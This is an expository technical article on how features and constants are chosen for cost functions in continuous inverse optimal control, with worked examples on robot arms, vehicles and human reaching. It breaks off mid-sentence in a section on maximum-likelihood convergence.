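# Feature design and cost parameterization in continuous inverse optimal control

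## How a cost is inferred from demonstrated motions

Inverse optimal control is the problem of inferring, from recorded motions, the cost function that the person or machine making them was trying to keep low. A cost function assigns a number to every possible motion. In ordinary optimal control, an engineer writes the cost function and a computer searches for the motion with the lowest number. Machine-learning researchers usually call the inverse problem inverse reinforcement learning and work with a reward function, which is the cost function with its sign reversed. The problem is continuous when positions, speeds and forces are real numbers rather than squares on a grid, as they are for robot arms, cars and people on foot.

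Most of the methods discussed here share a probabilistic model from *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), which used it to predict the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. That problem was discrete, with one state for each of some 300,000 road segments. *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) adapted the model to remain computationally tractable in large, continuous state and action spaces. The model is still in use. *Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (Morales and Ferreri, 2026) fits it to pairs of people who drove small single-passenger vehicles next to each other while they talked.

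### A cup, a laptop and a table

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a task in which a robot arm with seven joints moves a cup from a shelf down to a kitchen table, with a laptop in the way. A person guides the arm by hand through the motion once or a few times, and the robot has to infer from this how the person wants cups carried.

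The arm's state at time step t, xₜ, is the list of numbers that, together with the future actions, determines the arm's later motion. For a rigid arm, these numbers are the joint angles and joint velocities. The action uₜ is what drives the arm during that step, here the joint torques. The dynamics, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ), give the next state from the current state and action. A trajectory, ξ, is the sequence of states and actions in one motion, and a demonstration is a trajectory that the person produced.

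A feature is a number computed from a trajectory by a fixed formula. Bobu and colleagues used three: the squared speed of the motion, the distance between cup and table, and the depth to which the cup enters a sphere around the laptop. Each is a sum over time steps, so that

Φᵢ(ξ) = Σₜ φᵢ(xₜ, uₜ),

where φᵢ is the value at a single step. Stacking the three sums gives a vector Φ(ξ). The cost is then a weighted sum,

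C(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + θ₃Φ₃(ξ),

and the weights θ are the only thing that learning changes. Such a cost goes by the name of linear cost, which can mislead. It is linear in the weights, while the features themselves may be as nonlinear in the joint angles as the designer likes (distance to a table already is). With θ = (0, 1, 0) only the distance to the table counts, and the cheapest motion keeps the cup low all the way. Put weight on the third feature as well and the cup starts to bend its path around the laptop.

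### A probability for every trajectory

Inferring θ by searching for weights that make the demonstration the lowest-cost trajectory fails for two reasons. First, people do not move optimally, especially when pushing a heavy robot arm, so often no nonzero weights make the demonstration optimal. Second, setting every weight to zero makes any demonstration optimal, because all trajectories then have the same cost.

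Ziebart and colleagues replaced the demand for optimality with a probability. In the cost sign, their maximum entropy model reads

P(ξ | θ) = exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ)) / Z(θ),  with Z(θ) = ∫ exp(−β θ · Φ(ξ′)) dξ′.

Z is the integral over all trajectories ξ′ that start from the same state and obey the dynamics, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Trajectories of equal cost are equally likely, and with β = 1, each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.7 times less likely. When the confidence parameter β is zero, the model describes someone who moves at random, and as β grows, the model approaches a perfect optimiser. Only the product of β and the weights θ affects the probabilities, so doubling θ and halving β changes nothing. Bobu and colleagues therefore fix the length of θ at one. Below, β is fixed at 1 instead, and the length of θ can vary.

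The name comes from a second derivation of the same formula. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues), which models pedestrians avoiding one another, starts from the requirement that the model's average features equal the averages in the demonstrations. Many distributions over trajectories meet this requirement. Choosing the one with the highest entropy, roughly the most spread out, gives the exponential form above, with the weights as the multipliers that enforce the requirement. This derivation avoids assuming more than the averages contain, but it is not evidence that human errors follow this distribution. The model will fit poorly for someone who always swings a little too wide.

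For most continuous tasks, the normalizing constant Z cannot be computed exactly because it is an integral over every feasible motion. Bobu and colleagues approximated it with a sum over 1,500 trajectories from a motion planner, while Levine and Koltun used a Gaussian around each demonstration.

### From demonstrations to weights

Learning means choosing the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. For one demonstration ξ, the logarithm of its probability is

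log P(ξ | θ) = −θ · Φ(ξ) − log Z(θ).

Differentiate with respect to θ. The first term gives −Φ(ξ). For the second, the derivative of Z is −∫ Φ(ξ′) exp(−θ · Φ(ξ′)) dξ′; dividing by Z turns the exponential back into a probability, and the two minus signs cancel. What remains is the average of Φ under the model, written E[Φ]. Averaged over all demonstrations, whose mean features are F, the gradient is

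E[Φ] − F,

the features the model predicts minus the features the person produced. In the reward sign, which Ziebart and colleagues use, the order is reversed.

If the model's motions come closer to the laptop than the person's did, the laptop component of the gradient is positive, and a step along the gradient raises the cost of being close to the laptop. If the model's motions are slower and gentler than the person's, the step lowers the weight on speed. When the predicted and demonstrated feature averages agree, every component is zero and the weights stop changing. The log likelihood of a linear cost is concave, because its matrix of second derivatives is minus the covariance of the features, so a point with zero gradient is a global maximum.

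An example with invented numbers shows one learning step. Suppose the arm can carry the cup in only three ways, so the integral becomes a sum of three terms, and only two features count, effort and closeness to the laptop. The person gives four demonstrations: one straight over the laptop, two with a modest detour, and one with a wide detour. Averaged over these demonstrations, effort is 2.25 and closeness is 1.25. Learning starts from the weights (1, 0.5).

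| Path | Effort | Closeness to laptop | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the laptop | 1 | 3 | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Modest detour | 2 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Wide detour | 4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

At the starting weights the three paths cost 2.5, 2.5 and 4, which gives the probabilities in the fourth column. The model's average effort is 1.75 and its average closeness is 1.80. Subtracting the demonstrated averages gives a gradient of (−0.50, +0.55). With a step size of 0.5, the weight on effort falls from 1 to 0.75 and the weight on closeness rises from 0.5 to 0.775. The new averages are 2.27 and 1.21, close to the demonstrated averages, and after further steps both weights settle at about 0.69.

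At that point the model also reproduces the frequencies of the three paths (a quarter, a half and a quarter), but only because the example is so small that two averages are enough to determine three probabilities. Over a continuum of trajectories, a few averages leave almost everything else about the distribution undetermined, and the exponential form determines the rest.

If all four demonstrations had taken the modest detour, the weights would never have converged, because raising both together always makes that path more probable. Morales and Ferreri guard against this by subtracting a small multiple of the squared weights from the likelihood. They otherwise fit the weights much as in the toy case. At each sampled instant, their planner generates a finite set of candidate motions for the next three seconds, and they treat the candidate closest to what the driver did as the driver's choice.

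Suppose the person's true cost is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. The average true cost is then w · E[Φ] for the model's motions and w · F for the demonstrations, so when E[Φ] = F the two are equal for any w. The learner therefore does as well on average as the demonstrator, by the demonstrator's own standard, without having to identify w. Ziebart and colleagues base their performance guarantee on this argument. The guarantee applies only to the scenes in which the demonstrations took place, and only if the true cost is built from the listed features. If the person also wants the cup kept away from their body, a case Bobu and colleagues simulate, all three averages can agree while the cup passes in front of someone's face.

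### Reproducing, predicting, recovering

People fit such models for different purposes, and success at one is easily mistaken for success at another. The least demanding purpose is to reproduce the demonstrated motion. Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They learned weights for people pointing at a bar, planned the movement again with the learned cost, and measured how much the joint angles differed from the recording. A low error is informative in this test because the entire movement had to be generated from a few weights. But a robot that only needs to repeat a motion in an unchanged kitchen could play back the recording without a cost function.

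A learned cost is useful when the scene changes. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, describes a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If it copies actions, it learns to turn right at a certain intersection but has no action to copy at an intersection the expert never visited. If it learns that the expert prefers roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, it can plan a route anywhere. Planning from scratch with the learned cost is called re-optimization, and researchers can test it on motions held out from the fit. Ziebart and colleagues did so with 7,403 taxi trips. Their most probable route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a cost with no learned weights that picks the fastest route. The learned cost is better, but the narrow gap shows that very different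 assumptions about what drivers care about can predict nearly the same roads.

A cost function can predict choices well and still produce motion that differs from the demonstrations. In simulation, Morales and Ferreri's vehicles held a formation suited to conversation for 60.5% to 68.9% of the time among obstacles, depending on the direction of travel. The human drivers did so for 34% to 36% of the time. The vehicles also kept to one formation, while the people alternated between two. Some of this difference is expected, since a planner that always takes the lowest-cost motion will vary less than people do. The driving data cannot show whether the drivers would have liked to hold formation more often or didn't care that much.

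The last and most ambitious purpose is to recover what the demonstrator values. Ziebart and colleagues call recovery of the exact weights ill-posed, because many settings make the same behaviour optimal. Recovery is also hard to check with people, because their true reward is normally unknown. Levine and Koltun knew the true reward in their simulated tasks, so they could plan with the learned one from 32 new starting points and measure how much true reward the resulting paths lost. For human drivers, they compared average speeds and time spent close to other cars instead, which tests only behaviour. Different values can produce the same behaviour. For example, someone may keep the cup low because they worry about spills or because they don't want it near their face, and both motives produce the same motion while they stand beside a low table. If their motive is to keep the cup away from their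 face, a robot that has learned "stay close to the table" will predict them well while they stand but badly once they sit down.

The learner can represent the second motive only if someone wrote a feature for it. Bobu and colleagues point out that a designer who picks a class of cost functions assumes that it contains what the person wants. In the exact model, the gradient depends on demonstrations given in the same scene only through the averages F, so anything about the motions that leaves those averages unchanged has no effect on the learned weights. The designer chooses Φ before anyone demonstrates a motion, and that choice limits what the robot can conclude about the person.

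## Formulas for smoothness, clearance, goal distance and effort

Most feature sets for arms, vehicles and walking people use four families of formulas, which measure how smooth a motion is, how close it comes to things it should avoid, how far it is from its goal, and how much effort it takes. In the formulas below, q is the joint angles, p is the position of the hand or the object it carries, Δt is the time between steps, and T is the duration of the motion. A prime marks a time derivative.

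### Smoothness

A smoothness feature squares a derivative of the position and adds it up over the motion. The usual choices are velocity, acceleration and jerk, which is the rate of change of acceleration:

∫ ‖p′‖² dt,  ∫ ‖p″‖² dt,  ∫ ‖p‴‖² dt.

For a recorded motion, differences between neighbouring steps stand in for the derivatives, so (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)/Δt is the velocity.

With the start, the end and the duration fixed, each formula has a different minimum. Squared velocity is lowest for a straight line at constant speed, with an abrupt start and stop. If the hand must start and end at rest, squared acceleration is lowest when the speed rises and falls along a parabola. The hand still lurches at the start, because its acceleration jumps. If the acceleration must be zero at both ends as well, the motion with the least squared jerk is

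p(t) = p₀ + (p₁ − p₀)(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵),  with s = t/T.

In the minimum jerk model of human reaching, the hand's speed follows a bell-shaped curve that peaks at 1.875 times the average speed. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) uses this model to simulate the hand of a person giving someone an object. The model has no parameters to learn, but it needs a start, an end and a duration.

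The duration has to come from outside because all three features reward slowness. Over a distance D, their lowest possible values are D²/T, 12D²/T³ and 720D²/T⁵. Taking twice as long divides these by 2, 8 and 32, so a planner that may choose the duration will choose the longest one allowed. Squared velocity measures little besides slowness. Suppose one person reaches half a metre in one second along the minimum jerk curve, and another takes two seconds with a tremor of 1 mm, eight times a second:

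| Feature (integral over the motion) | Brisk, steady reach | Slow, trembling reach |
|---|---|---|
| Squared velocity | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Squared acceleration | 4.3 | 6.9 |
| Squared jerk | 180 | about 16,000 |

A designer who uses squared velocity as the smoothness feature has ranked the trembling hand as the smoother one.

Squared jerk detects the tremor because it is sensitive to small, fast changes in position, but this also makes it sensitive to measurement noise. If a motion-capture system samples 100 times a second with random errors of 0.1 mm, the third differences carry errors of about 450 m/s³, while the jerk of the steady reach never exceeds 30 m/s³. The feature then mostly measures recording error. Since planned motions contain no such noise, the average squared jerk is far higher in the demonstrations than in the model's predictions, and learning pushes the weight on jerk towards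 zero even for a very smooth mover. Filtering the recording first helps, but the filter's cutoff is another constant to choose.

### Clearance

The simplest clearance feature is a penalty inside a radius. Bobu and colleagues use max(0, L − ‖p − p_laptop‖), which is zero outside a sphere of radius L around the laptop and rises linearly to L at its centre. *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti, 2025) uses a quadratic penalty inside a fixed margin.

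A Gaussian bump, exp(−‖p − m‖²/2σ²), falls smoothly from 1 at its centre m to 0.61 at a distance of σ and 0.14 at 2σ, and it never reaches zero. In Levine and Koltun's driving simulator, bumps cover the front, back and sides of each of the other cars. A bump can repel or attract, depending on the learned reward. The reward learned from a tailgater is high behind other cars, and the one learned from an aggressive driver is high in front of them. A bump is flat at its top, so it gives no sideways push to a path that runs exactly through the centre of an obstacle.

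Both formulas treat an obstacle as a point with a halo. The motion planner CHOMP, which takes a rough path and improves it step by step, works with the shape of the obstacle. Ratliff, Zucker and Bagnell, in *CHOMP*, first compute a signed distance d for every point of the room: positive outside obstacles, zero on their surfaces, negative inside. The cost of a point is then

c = −d + ε/2  where d < 0,
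c = (d − ε)²/2ε  where 0 ≤ d ≤ ε,
c = 0  where d > ε.

Inside the obstacle, the cost grows linearly with depth, so a path that starts in collision still has a direction in which to improve. In a shell of thickness ε around the obstacle, the cost falls off quadratically. The cost and its slope are continuous where the pieces meet, with value ε/2 and slope −1 at the surface, and both zero at distance ε.

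CHOMP then multiplies c by the speed of the body point before integrating over time and over the body. Ratliff and colleagues explain that if c were integrated over time alone, the robot could lower its obstacle cost by crossing a dangerous region faster. Speed multiplied by time is distance, so with the extra factor the integral runs along the length of the path, and changing the speed profile no longer changes the obstacle cost. For example, if c is 0.1 along a 30 cm stretch, the cost without the factor is 0.1 at 0.3 m/s and 0.05 at 0.6 m/s. With the factor, it is 0.03 at both speeds.

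This settles the choice of formula for a planner, but when inferring what a person wants, each formula assumes the person values something different. Suppose someone slows down to set a cup carefully beside a laptop. A plain sum over time steps grows with every extra moment inside the sphere, so the person's care looks like indifference to the laptop. The CHOMP version avoids that error but makes the opposite one, because it assigns zero cost to holding a cup motionless above the keyboard for ten seconds.

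The size of the penalty matters as well as its shape. In *Gaussian Process Distance Fields Obstacle and Ground Constraints for Safe Navigation* (2024), the planner's whole objective for a moving robot reads

∫ (½‖p′‖² + λ c(p) ‖p′‖) dt,

with one weight λ for the obstacle term. Suppose a point has one second to travel one metre, with a panel 2 cm thick in the way and ε at 10 cm. Going straight through the panel adds about 0.0044 to the obstacle integral. A collision-free detour of 1.2 m raises the smoothness term from 0.50 to 0.72. With λ = 1 the cheaper path goes through the panel, and only above a λ of about 50 does it go around. The planning study *Unsupervised Path Regression Networks* (2020) shows how much such settings matter. On 150 problems, the CHOMP cost with λ and ε both at their default of 1 succeeded in about 41% of cases. After calibration on a single simple scene it succeeded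 in about 79%, which is better but also shows that constants tuned in one scene do not carry over to all others.

Another problem with thin obstacles is that, as Merkt, Ivan and Vijayakumar (2019) point out, a penalty checked only at discrete steps can miss a collision between steps, unless the steps are very dense or the margin is so large that the robot can no longer work near objects. *Speeding Up Optimization-based Motion Planning through Deep Learning* (2023) deals with this by checking substeps interpolated between the trajectory's steps.

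### Distance to the goal

A goal feature can apply at the last step only, ‖p_T − p_goal‖², or at every step, ∫ ‖p − p_goal‖² dt. The terminal version depends only on where the hand ends up, while the running version also favours getting there early. Suppose two people make the same one-metre reach, but one first waits a second for a colleague to move an arm out of the way. The terminal feature is the same for both, but the running feature is larger by 1 m²·s for the person who waited, so a learner that uses it will infer that this person puts less weight on reaching the goal.

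Squaring the distance makes the feature insensitive close to the target. A common remedy is a logarithm, log(r² + α), where r is the distance to the goal and α a small constant that keeps the value finite at r = 0. With distances in metres and α = 0.0001, the two formulas reward the same progress very differently:

| Progress towards the goal | Drop in squared distance | Drop in logarithmic distance |
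|---|---|---|
| From 1 m to 10 cm | 0.99 | 4.6 |
| From 10 cm to 1 cm | 0.0099 | 3.9 |
| From 1 cm to the exact spot | 0.0001 | 0.7 |

With the squared version, the last centimetre accounts for one ten-thousandth of the cost of the whole approach, so a planner will stop short if that saves a little effort. Such a cost would make a demonstrator threading a needle look careless. The logarithm suits needle threading but not a person who puts a cup down anywhere within reach, because it treats moving from 10 cm to 1 cm away as nearly as important as covering the first 90 cm.

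The goal can also be a hard constraint. In their 2026 pointing study, Mehrdad and colleagues require the hand to reach the bar's horizontal position at the last step. Because the bar is vertical, this constraint leaves the hand's final height free, and the other features determine it. The model rules out falling short of the bar, so the constraint has no weight, and nothing can be learned about how much reaching the bar matters compared with comfort.

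For vehicles that keep going, Morales and Ferreri instead use progress along the route, the only term in their cost function that rewards motion. Without it, standing still would satisfy every other term. Their drivers were almost always cruising, and a fit to cruising data alone doesn't penalize standing still, so Morales and Ferreri drew a quarter of their samples from moments when the speed was below 0.6 m/s.

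### Effort

Common effort features for arms are computed from the joint torques τ: squared torque, ∫ ‖τ‖² dt, squared torque change, ∫ ‖τ′‖² dt, and mechanical energy, ∫ |q′ · τ| dt. Penalizing squared torque favors postures in which gravity puts little load on the joints. Penalizing torque change favors torques that build up and fade gradually, however large they are. Mechanical energy counts torque only at joints that are moving.

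Holding a cup still at arm's length shows how squared torque, torque change and energy differ. The outstretched arm loads the shoulder with about 10 newton-metres, which adds 100 to the squared-torque feature every second. The torque-change and energy features do not increase, even though the posture is tiring. Squared torque computed from motion alone overestimates effort when the person leans on something. If the forearm rests on a table, the shoulder exerts almost no torque, but the calculation omits the table's support and gives the same torque as for an unsupported arm.

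Many papers use the squared action, ∫ ‖u‖² dt, for effort, but its meaning depends on what the action is. It is squared torque for Levine and Koltun's simulated arm, where the actions are joint torques. Morales and Ferreri's vehicles take commands for speed and turning rate, so a squared action would penalise going fast, which has little to do with effort. In a driving simulator with gas, brakes and steering as actions, it would add squared pedal positions to a squared steering angle.

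It also matters whose effort the formula measures. When a person guides a robot arm by hand, the robot's motors often carry the arm's weight, and Bobu and colleagues assume that the person cares only about where the arm goes, so their cost for demonstrations leaves out effort. When a person pushes the moving arm to correct it, the cost includes the squared torque of the push, because the researchers assume that people want to correct the robot with as little force as possible.

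### Four complete feature sets

Written out in full, the three features that Bobu and colleagues use for carrying a cup are:

Φ₁ = Σₜ ((xₜ − xₜ₋₁)/Δt)²
Φ₂ = Σₜ ‖xₜ − x_table‖
Φ₃ = Σₜ max(0, L − ‖xₜ − x_laptop‖)

The first is a smoothness feature (Bobu and colleagues call it efficiency) and the third is a clearance feature. There is no goal feature because every motion ends at the same place. The three formulas leave some details open. The letter x stands for both the state, whose rate of change is squared in Φ₁, and the position compared with the table in Φ₂. If x_table is the nearest point of the tabletop, Φ₂ measures height. If it is one marked spot, a cup moving just above the surface but far from the spot is penalized for that distance, so Φ₂ acts as a kind of goal feature.

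For pointing at a bar, Mehrdad and colleagues offer the learner seven candidates from studies of human motor control. They multiply each by Δt and sum it over the movement:

| Feature | Value at one step | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Hand velocity | ‖p′‖² | Smoothness |
| Joint velocity | ‖q′‖² | Smoothness |
| Joint acceleration | ‖q″‖² | Smoothness |
| Geodesic | q′ · M(q) q′ | Smoothness, weighted by mass |
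| Energy | \|q′ · τ\| | Effort |
| Joint torque | ‖τ‖² | Effort |
| Joint torque change | ‖τ′‖² | Effort |

M(q) is the arm's mass matrix, so the geodesic term is twice the kinetic energy. The set has no jerk feature, and it has no clearance feature because there were no obstacles. Mehrdad and colleagues also cut each movement into short windows and learn separate weights for each window, so the seven formulas lead to many more than seven weights.

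Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) simulate a seven-joint robot arm that has to reach a target among four boxes. They enclose the last four links in capsules and define one clearance feature for each capsule-box pair, 16 in all. They also include squared distance to the goal, squared state and squared control. Every feature except squared control also appears as a terminal feature, for a total of 37. Squared state is meant to keep the numbers small, but it pulls the robot towards its starting point while the goal feature pulls it towards the target. One of the two older algorithms in the comparison failed to balance these two features, and its robot stayed mostly still.

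Morales and Ferreri build all but one of their features as deviations from a preferred value:

cost = Σᵢ (wᵢ/σᵢ) · average over the horizon of |fᵢ − fᵢ*|.

Here fᵢ is a measured quantity such as the separation of the two vehicles, fᵢ* is its preferred value, σᵢ is a scale and wᵢ is the weight. The preferred acceleration is zero, which makes its term an ordinary smoothness penalty. Separation needs a nonzero preferred value because the drivers kept about 1.4 m apart, and a plain penalty could only push the vehicles closer together or farther apart. The preferred speed depends on the curvature of the path, and the preferred separation depends on the distance to the nearest obstacle, so the same weights work for both riding side by side and passing a cone in single file.

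### Constants, coordinates and units

Learning changes only the weights, so every constant inside a formula stays as the designer set it. If L is 20 cm and a person begins to steer away from the laptop at 40 cm, the penalty is zero at both 25 cm and 40 cm, so no weight can express the person's preference for the greater distance. Learning also leaves ε in the CHOMP cost, σ in a Gaussian bump and α in the logarithm fixed. In the vehicle study, the preferred values and scales likewise come from outside the maximum entropy fit. These constants often reflect the designer's opinion about the task as much as the choice of features does, but papers seldom discuss them at comparable length.

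The choice between joint angles and hand position also changes which motions a formula favors. Squared hand velocity favors moving the hand in a straight line. Squared joint velocity favors a straight line in the space of joint angles, which usually makes the hand travel along a curve. For an arm with two 30 cm links, moving the hand from 37 to 40 cm from the shoulder changes the elbow angle by about 7.5 degrees, while moving it from 57 to 60 cm, where the arm is fully stretched, changes it by 36 degrees. At equal duration, the second movement has about 24 times the squared joint velocity of the first but the same squared hand velocity. A person who likes to work at arm's length will therefore look inefficient if the formula uses joint velocity, but not if it uses hand velocity. *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, by Mainprice, Hayne and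 Berenson, uses both coordinate systems, measuring path length, squared velocity, squared acceleration and squared jerk in joint space and again in the space where the hand moves. It adds 16 distances between two people who share a table, from the wrist, elbow, shoulder and pelvis of one to each of the same four points on the other. For their obstacle cost, Ratliff and colleagues measure path length in physical space. An earlier method had measured it in joint space, and they report that the change substantially improved the planner in practice.

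The choice of units matters when a method restricts the weights. Without restrictions, if a distance is measured in centimetres instead of metres, dividing its weight by 100 keeps every trajectory's probability the same. But Bobu and colleagues, for example, search over a discrete set of weight vectors of length one. In metres, equal weights on the three cup features are (0.58, 0.58, 0.58). In centimetres, Φ₁ grows by a factor of 10,000 and the other two by 100, so the same preferences become (0.007, 0.71, 0.71). On a coarse grid, the nearest candidate would put no weight on speed. Units also matter under a penalty on squared weights, which falls hardest on features that need large weights because their values are small, and under the upper limit of 1 that Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti put on every weight for the robot arm.

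Dividing each feature by a typical value reduces the problem. The vehicle cost does this with σ, which is 0.3 m for separation and 0.2 m/s for speed. With the planner's weights of 2.00 and 3.00, being 10 cm away from the preferred separation adds as much cost as being about 4 cm/s away from the preferred speed. A feature can also be divided by its best possible value in the scene. The deep-learning planner with the substeps scales its length cost this way, so the direct path always has a cost of one. This makes scenes comparable for a planner, but it also assumes that an extra 20 cm matters less on a long reach than on a short one.

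### The time step

The number of steps in a trajectory is usually chosen for convenience, but it can change the cost. If a straight path of length 1 is travelled at constant speed in one second, using 10 steps makes each displacement 0.1 and its square 0.01, so the summed squared displacement is 0.1. With 20 steps, each square is 0.0025 and the sum is 0.05. If there is also a constant clearance penalty of 0.2 at each step, the summed penalty rises from 2 with 10 steps to 4 with 20.

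| Formula | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Squared displacement, summed | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Squared velocity, summed | 10 | 20 |
| Squared velocity × Δt, summed | 1 | 1 |
| Clearance penalty, summed | 2 | 4 |
| Clearance penalty × Δt, summed | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Doubling the sampling rate halves summed squared displacement and doubles summed clearance. The same weights then count clearance four times as heavily relative to smoothness, although the motion, the scene and the person are the same. For higher derivatives the shift is larger, reaching 16-fold for acceleration and 64-fold for jerk if the designer squares plain differences without dividing by the time step. Weights learned from recordings at one rate and used in a planner that runs at another can, without raising an error, make a robot keep far too much or far too little clearance.

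The cup cost divides displacement by Δt, so doubling the number of steps at a fixed duration doubles all three of its sums. The features' relative contributions stay the same, but the total cost doubles, which has the same effect as doubling the confidence parameter β. A trajectory that was three times as probable as another becomes nine times as probable. A value of β fitted to 10-step recordings therefore cannot be compared with one fitted to 20-step recordings.

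Multiplying each term in a sum over time steps by Δt makes the sum approximate an integral, so its value hardly changes once the steps are fine enough. Mainprice and colleagues do this for their general cost terms, and so do both studies led by Mehrdad. A terminal feature doesn't need the factor because it is a single value. In a cost that sums the running terms without Δt, doubling the number of steps would halve the influence of the goal. The CHOMP obstacle cost needs no correction, because it multiplies the penalty by the length of each piece of the path, and the pieces get shorter as their number grows. Averaging over the steps, as Morales and Ferreri do, also removes the dependence on the step count. This works for them because every candidate motion lasts three seconds. If durations varied, an average would penalize six seconds next to the laptop no more than three.

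### Features with and without derivatives

Some methods need more from a feature than its value. Levine and Koltun's Gaussian around each demonstration comes from approximating the total reward, as a function of the whole sequence of actions, by a quadratic. The normalizing constant then has a closed form. With g for the gradient of the total reward at the demonstrated actions, H for its matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian) and n for the number of action values, the log likelihood of the demonstration is approximately

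½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det(−H) − (n/2) log 2π.

Near a peak of the reward, the first term is negative, and it reaches zero when the demonstration is exactly at the peak. The second term grows as the peak gets sharper. For a linear cost, g and H are weighted sums of the features' gradients and Hessians, so a feature can affect the result only through its slope and curvature at the demonstrated motion.

A collision indicator, which is 1 at every step where the cup touches the laptop and 0 elsewhere, has zero slope and curvature at any demonstration that stays clear of the laptop, and neither exists at the boundary. This method's likelihood is therefore the same whatever weight the indicator has, so the weight cannot be learned from such demonstrations, however many there are. The penalty sphere has the same defect outside its radius. If someone always keeps the cup 30 cm from the laptop, this method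 cannot learn the weight of a penalty that ends at 20 cm. In the exact model, the same wide detours would raise the penalty's weight, because other possible motions do enter the sphere. A Gaussian bump has a slope almost everywhere, so a wide detour still affects the estimate of its weight.

The cost curves downwards near the peak of a clearance penalty. If such terms outweigh the squared action, the determinant of −H can become negative, which leaves its logarithm undefined. Levine and Koltun therefore add an artificial feature with zero slope and constant curvature. They initially give it enough weight to make the formula usable, then reduce that weight to zero during the fit. Logarithmic goal distance has the same problem because it curves downwards along the line to the goal at distances beyond √α.

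Levine and Koltun allow finite-difference derivatives when no formula is available, but they describe features with jumps as poorly suited to their method. Englert, Vien and Toussaint face a similar restriction in *Inverse KKT*. They look for weights under which each demonstration satisfies the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, the standard test for an optimum under constraints, and this test uses gradients. The CHOMP cost is smooth enough for a planner that needs only first derivatives. But its second derivative jumps from 0 to 1/ε at the obstacle's surface and back to 0 at distance ε, so a method that uses Hessians will treat two demonstrations a millimetre apart differently if they lie on opposite sides of that outer edge.

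The excluded features include some that people care about most. One is contact, since a hand either touches the door handle or does not. Many rules are also all-or-nothing, such as stopping before the line, never carrying liquid over a computer, or letting the other person go first. A designer can replace such a rule with a smooth step. For "do not touch", the step could be 1/(1 + exp(d/s)), where d is the distance to the object and s is a width. This turns the rule into another clearance feature, with s as another constant to choose. It also penalizes motions that break no rule. With s = 1 cm, a cup that passes 5 mm from the laptop incurs 0.38 of the full penalty.

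Englert and colleagues instead make contact an equality constraint, such as a distance of exactly zero between hand and handle, because minimising a cost does not guarantee that it reaches zero, and a hand that stops 2 mm short of a handle cannot open the door. To find the constraints, they propose a list of candidate features and pick those with the same value in every demonstration. The robot can then open doors and slide boxes. However, a constraint cannot represent a weak preference against contact, and a candidate is rejected if the person lets go early in even one demonstration.

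Methods that compare whole trajectories don't need derivatives of the features. The absolute deviations in the vehicle cost have a kink at the preferred value, where drivers spend much of their time, but this isn't a problem because the fit only compares the costs of a finite set of candidate motions. A collision indicator would also work in this fit if some of the candidates collided. Mainprice and colleagues learn from sampled trajectories too, but they discard every sample that hits something. An indicator would therefore be zero for all the motions they compare, and its weight would again have no effect.

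## Which motions and values a feature set can express

However well a designer chooses the constants and units, a weighted sum of features can distinguish two motions only if their feature values differ, and it can favour a motion only if some choice of weights gives that motion the lowest cost. Both limits can be worked out exactly in a problem with one unknown number.

Seen from above, a person carries a cup from the point (0, 0) to the point (2, 0) in two straight legs that meet at (1, y). The edge of a table runs along the line y = −1, and a laptop stands on a stool at (1, 0). The person wants a short path and half a unit of room when passing the laptop, and does not care about the table. They pass on the side away from the table, at y = 0.5. The designer did not think of the laptop and wrote two features:

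effort = 2 + 2y²,  table = (y + 1)².

Effort is the sum of the squared lengths of the two legs and is lowest for the straight path, y = 0. The table feature is the squared distance between the path's halfway point and the table's edge and is lowest at y = −1.

### Motions with equal features

In the maximum entropy model, the normalizing constant cancels when one divides the probabilities of two trajectories in the same scene:

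P(ξ₁ | θ) / P(ξ₂ | θ) = exp(−β θ · (Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂))).

If the two trajectories have equal features, the exponent is zero for every θ and β, so the model gives them the same probability whatever the demonstrations were. For example, passing the laptop at y = 0.5 and passing it at y = −0.5 both take an effort of 2.5. With effort as the only feature, the model assigns equal probability to the two sides, even if the person has never used the table side. Adding the table feature distinguishes them, because its value is 2.25 at y = 0.5 and 0.25 at y = −0.5.

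Neither feature depends on the laptop, however, so for any weights the model predicts the same behaviour whether or not the laptop is there. It also cannot represent a preference for keeping the cup upright, because tilting the cup does not change either feature's value.

The statement about equal probabilities assumes that each action has only one possible outcome. Correddu's course slides *Midterm 4* (2022) give the version for random dynamics, which multiplies the exponential by the probability of each transition in the trajectory. Two trajectories with equal features can then differ in probability, but only by a factor that does not depend on the weights.

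Some preferences cannot be expressed even when the motions have different features. If the features of one motion lie exactly between those of two others, its cost also lies between theirs, so no weights make it preferred to both. Suppose average speed is the only feature and the cup travels at a constant 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 m/s. A positive weight favours the slowest motion and a negative weight favours the fastest, so no weight expresses a preference for 0.5 m/s. Replacing speed with its square doesn't help, because the square also increases with speed. Using both speed and squared speed as features makes this preference expressible. With a weight of −1 on speed and 1 on squared speed, the cost is v² − v, which is lowest at 0.5 m/s, and other weights can move the minimum to any other speed. With these two features, learning can find a preferred speed, which Morales and Ferreri had to supply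 to their vehicle cost from outside the fit.

### What the best fit converges to

When no weights match the person's behaviour, maximum likelihood still returns an answer. Write P_D for the distribution from which the person's motions really come. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P_D to the model is the average, over the person's motions, of

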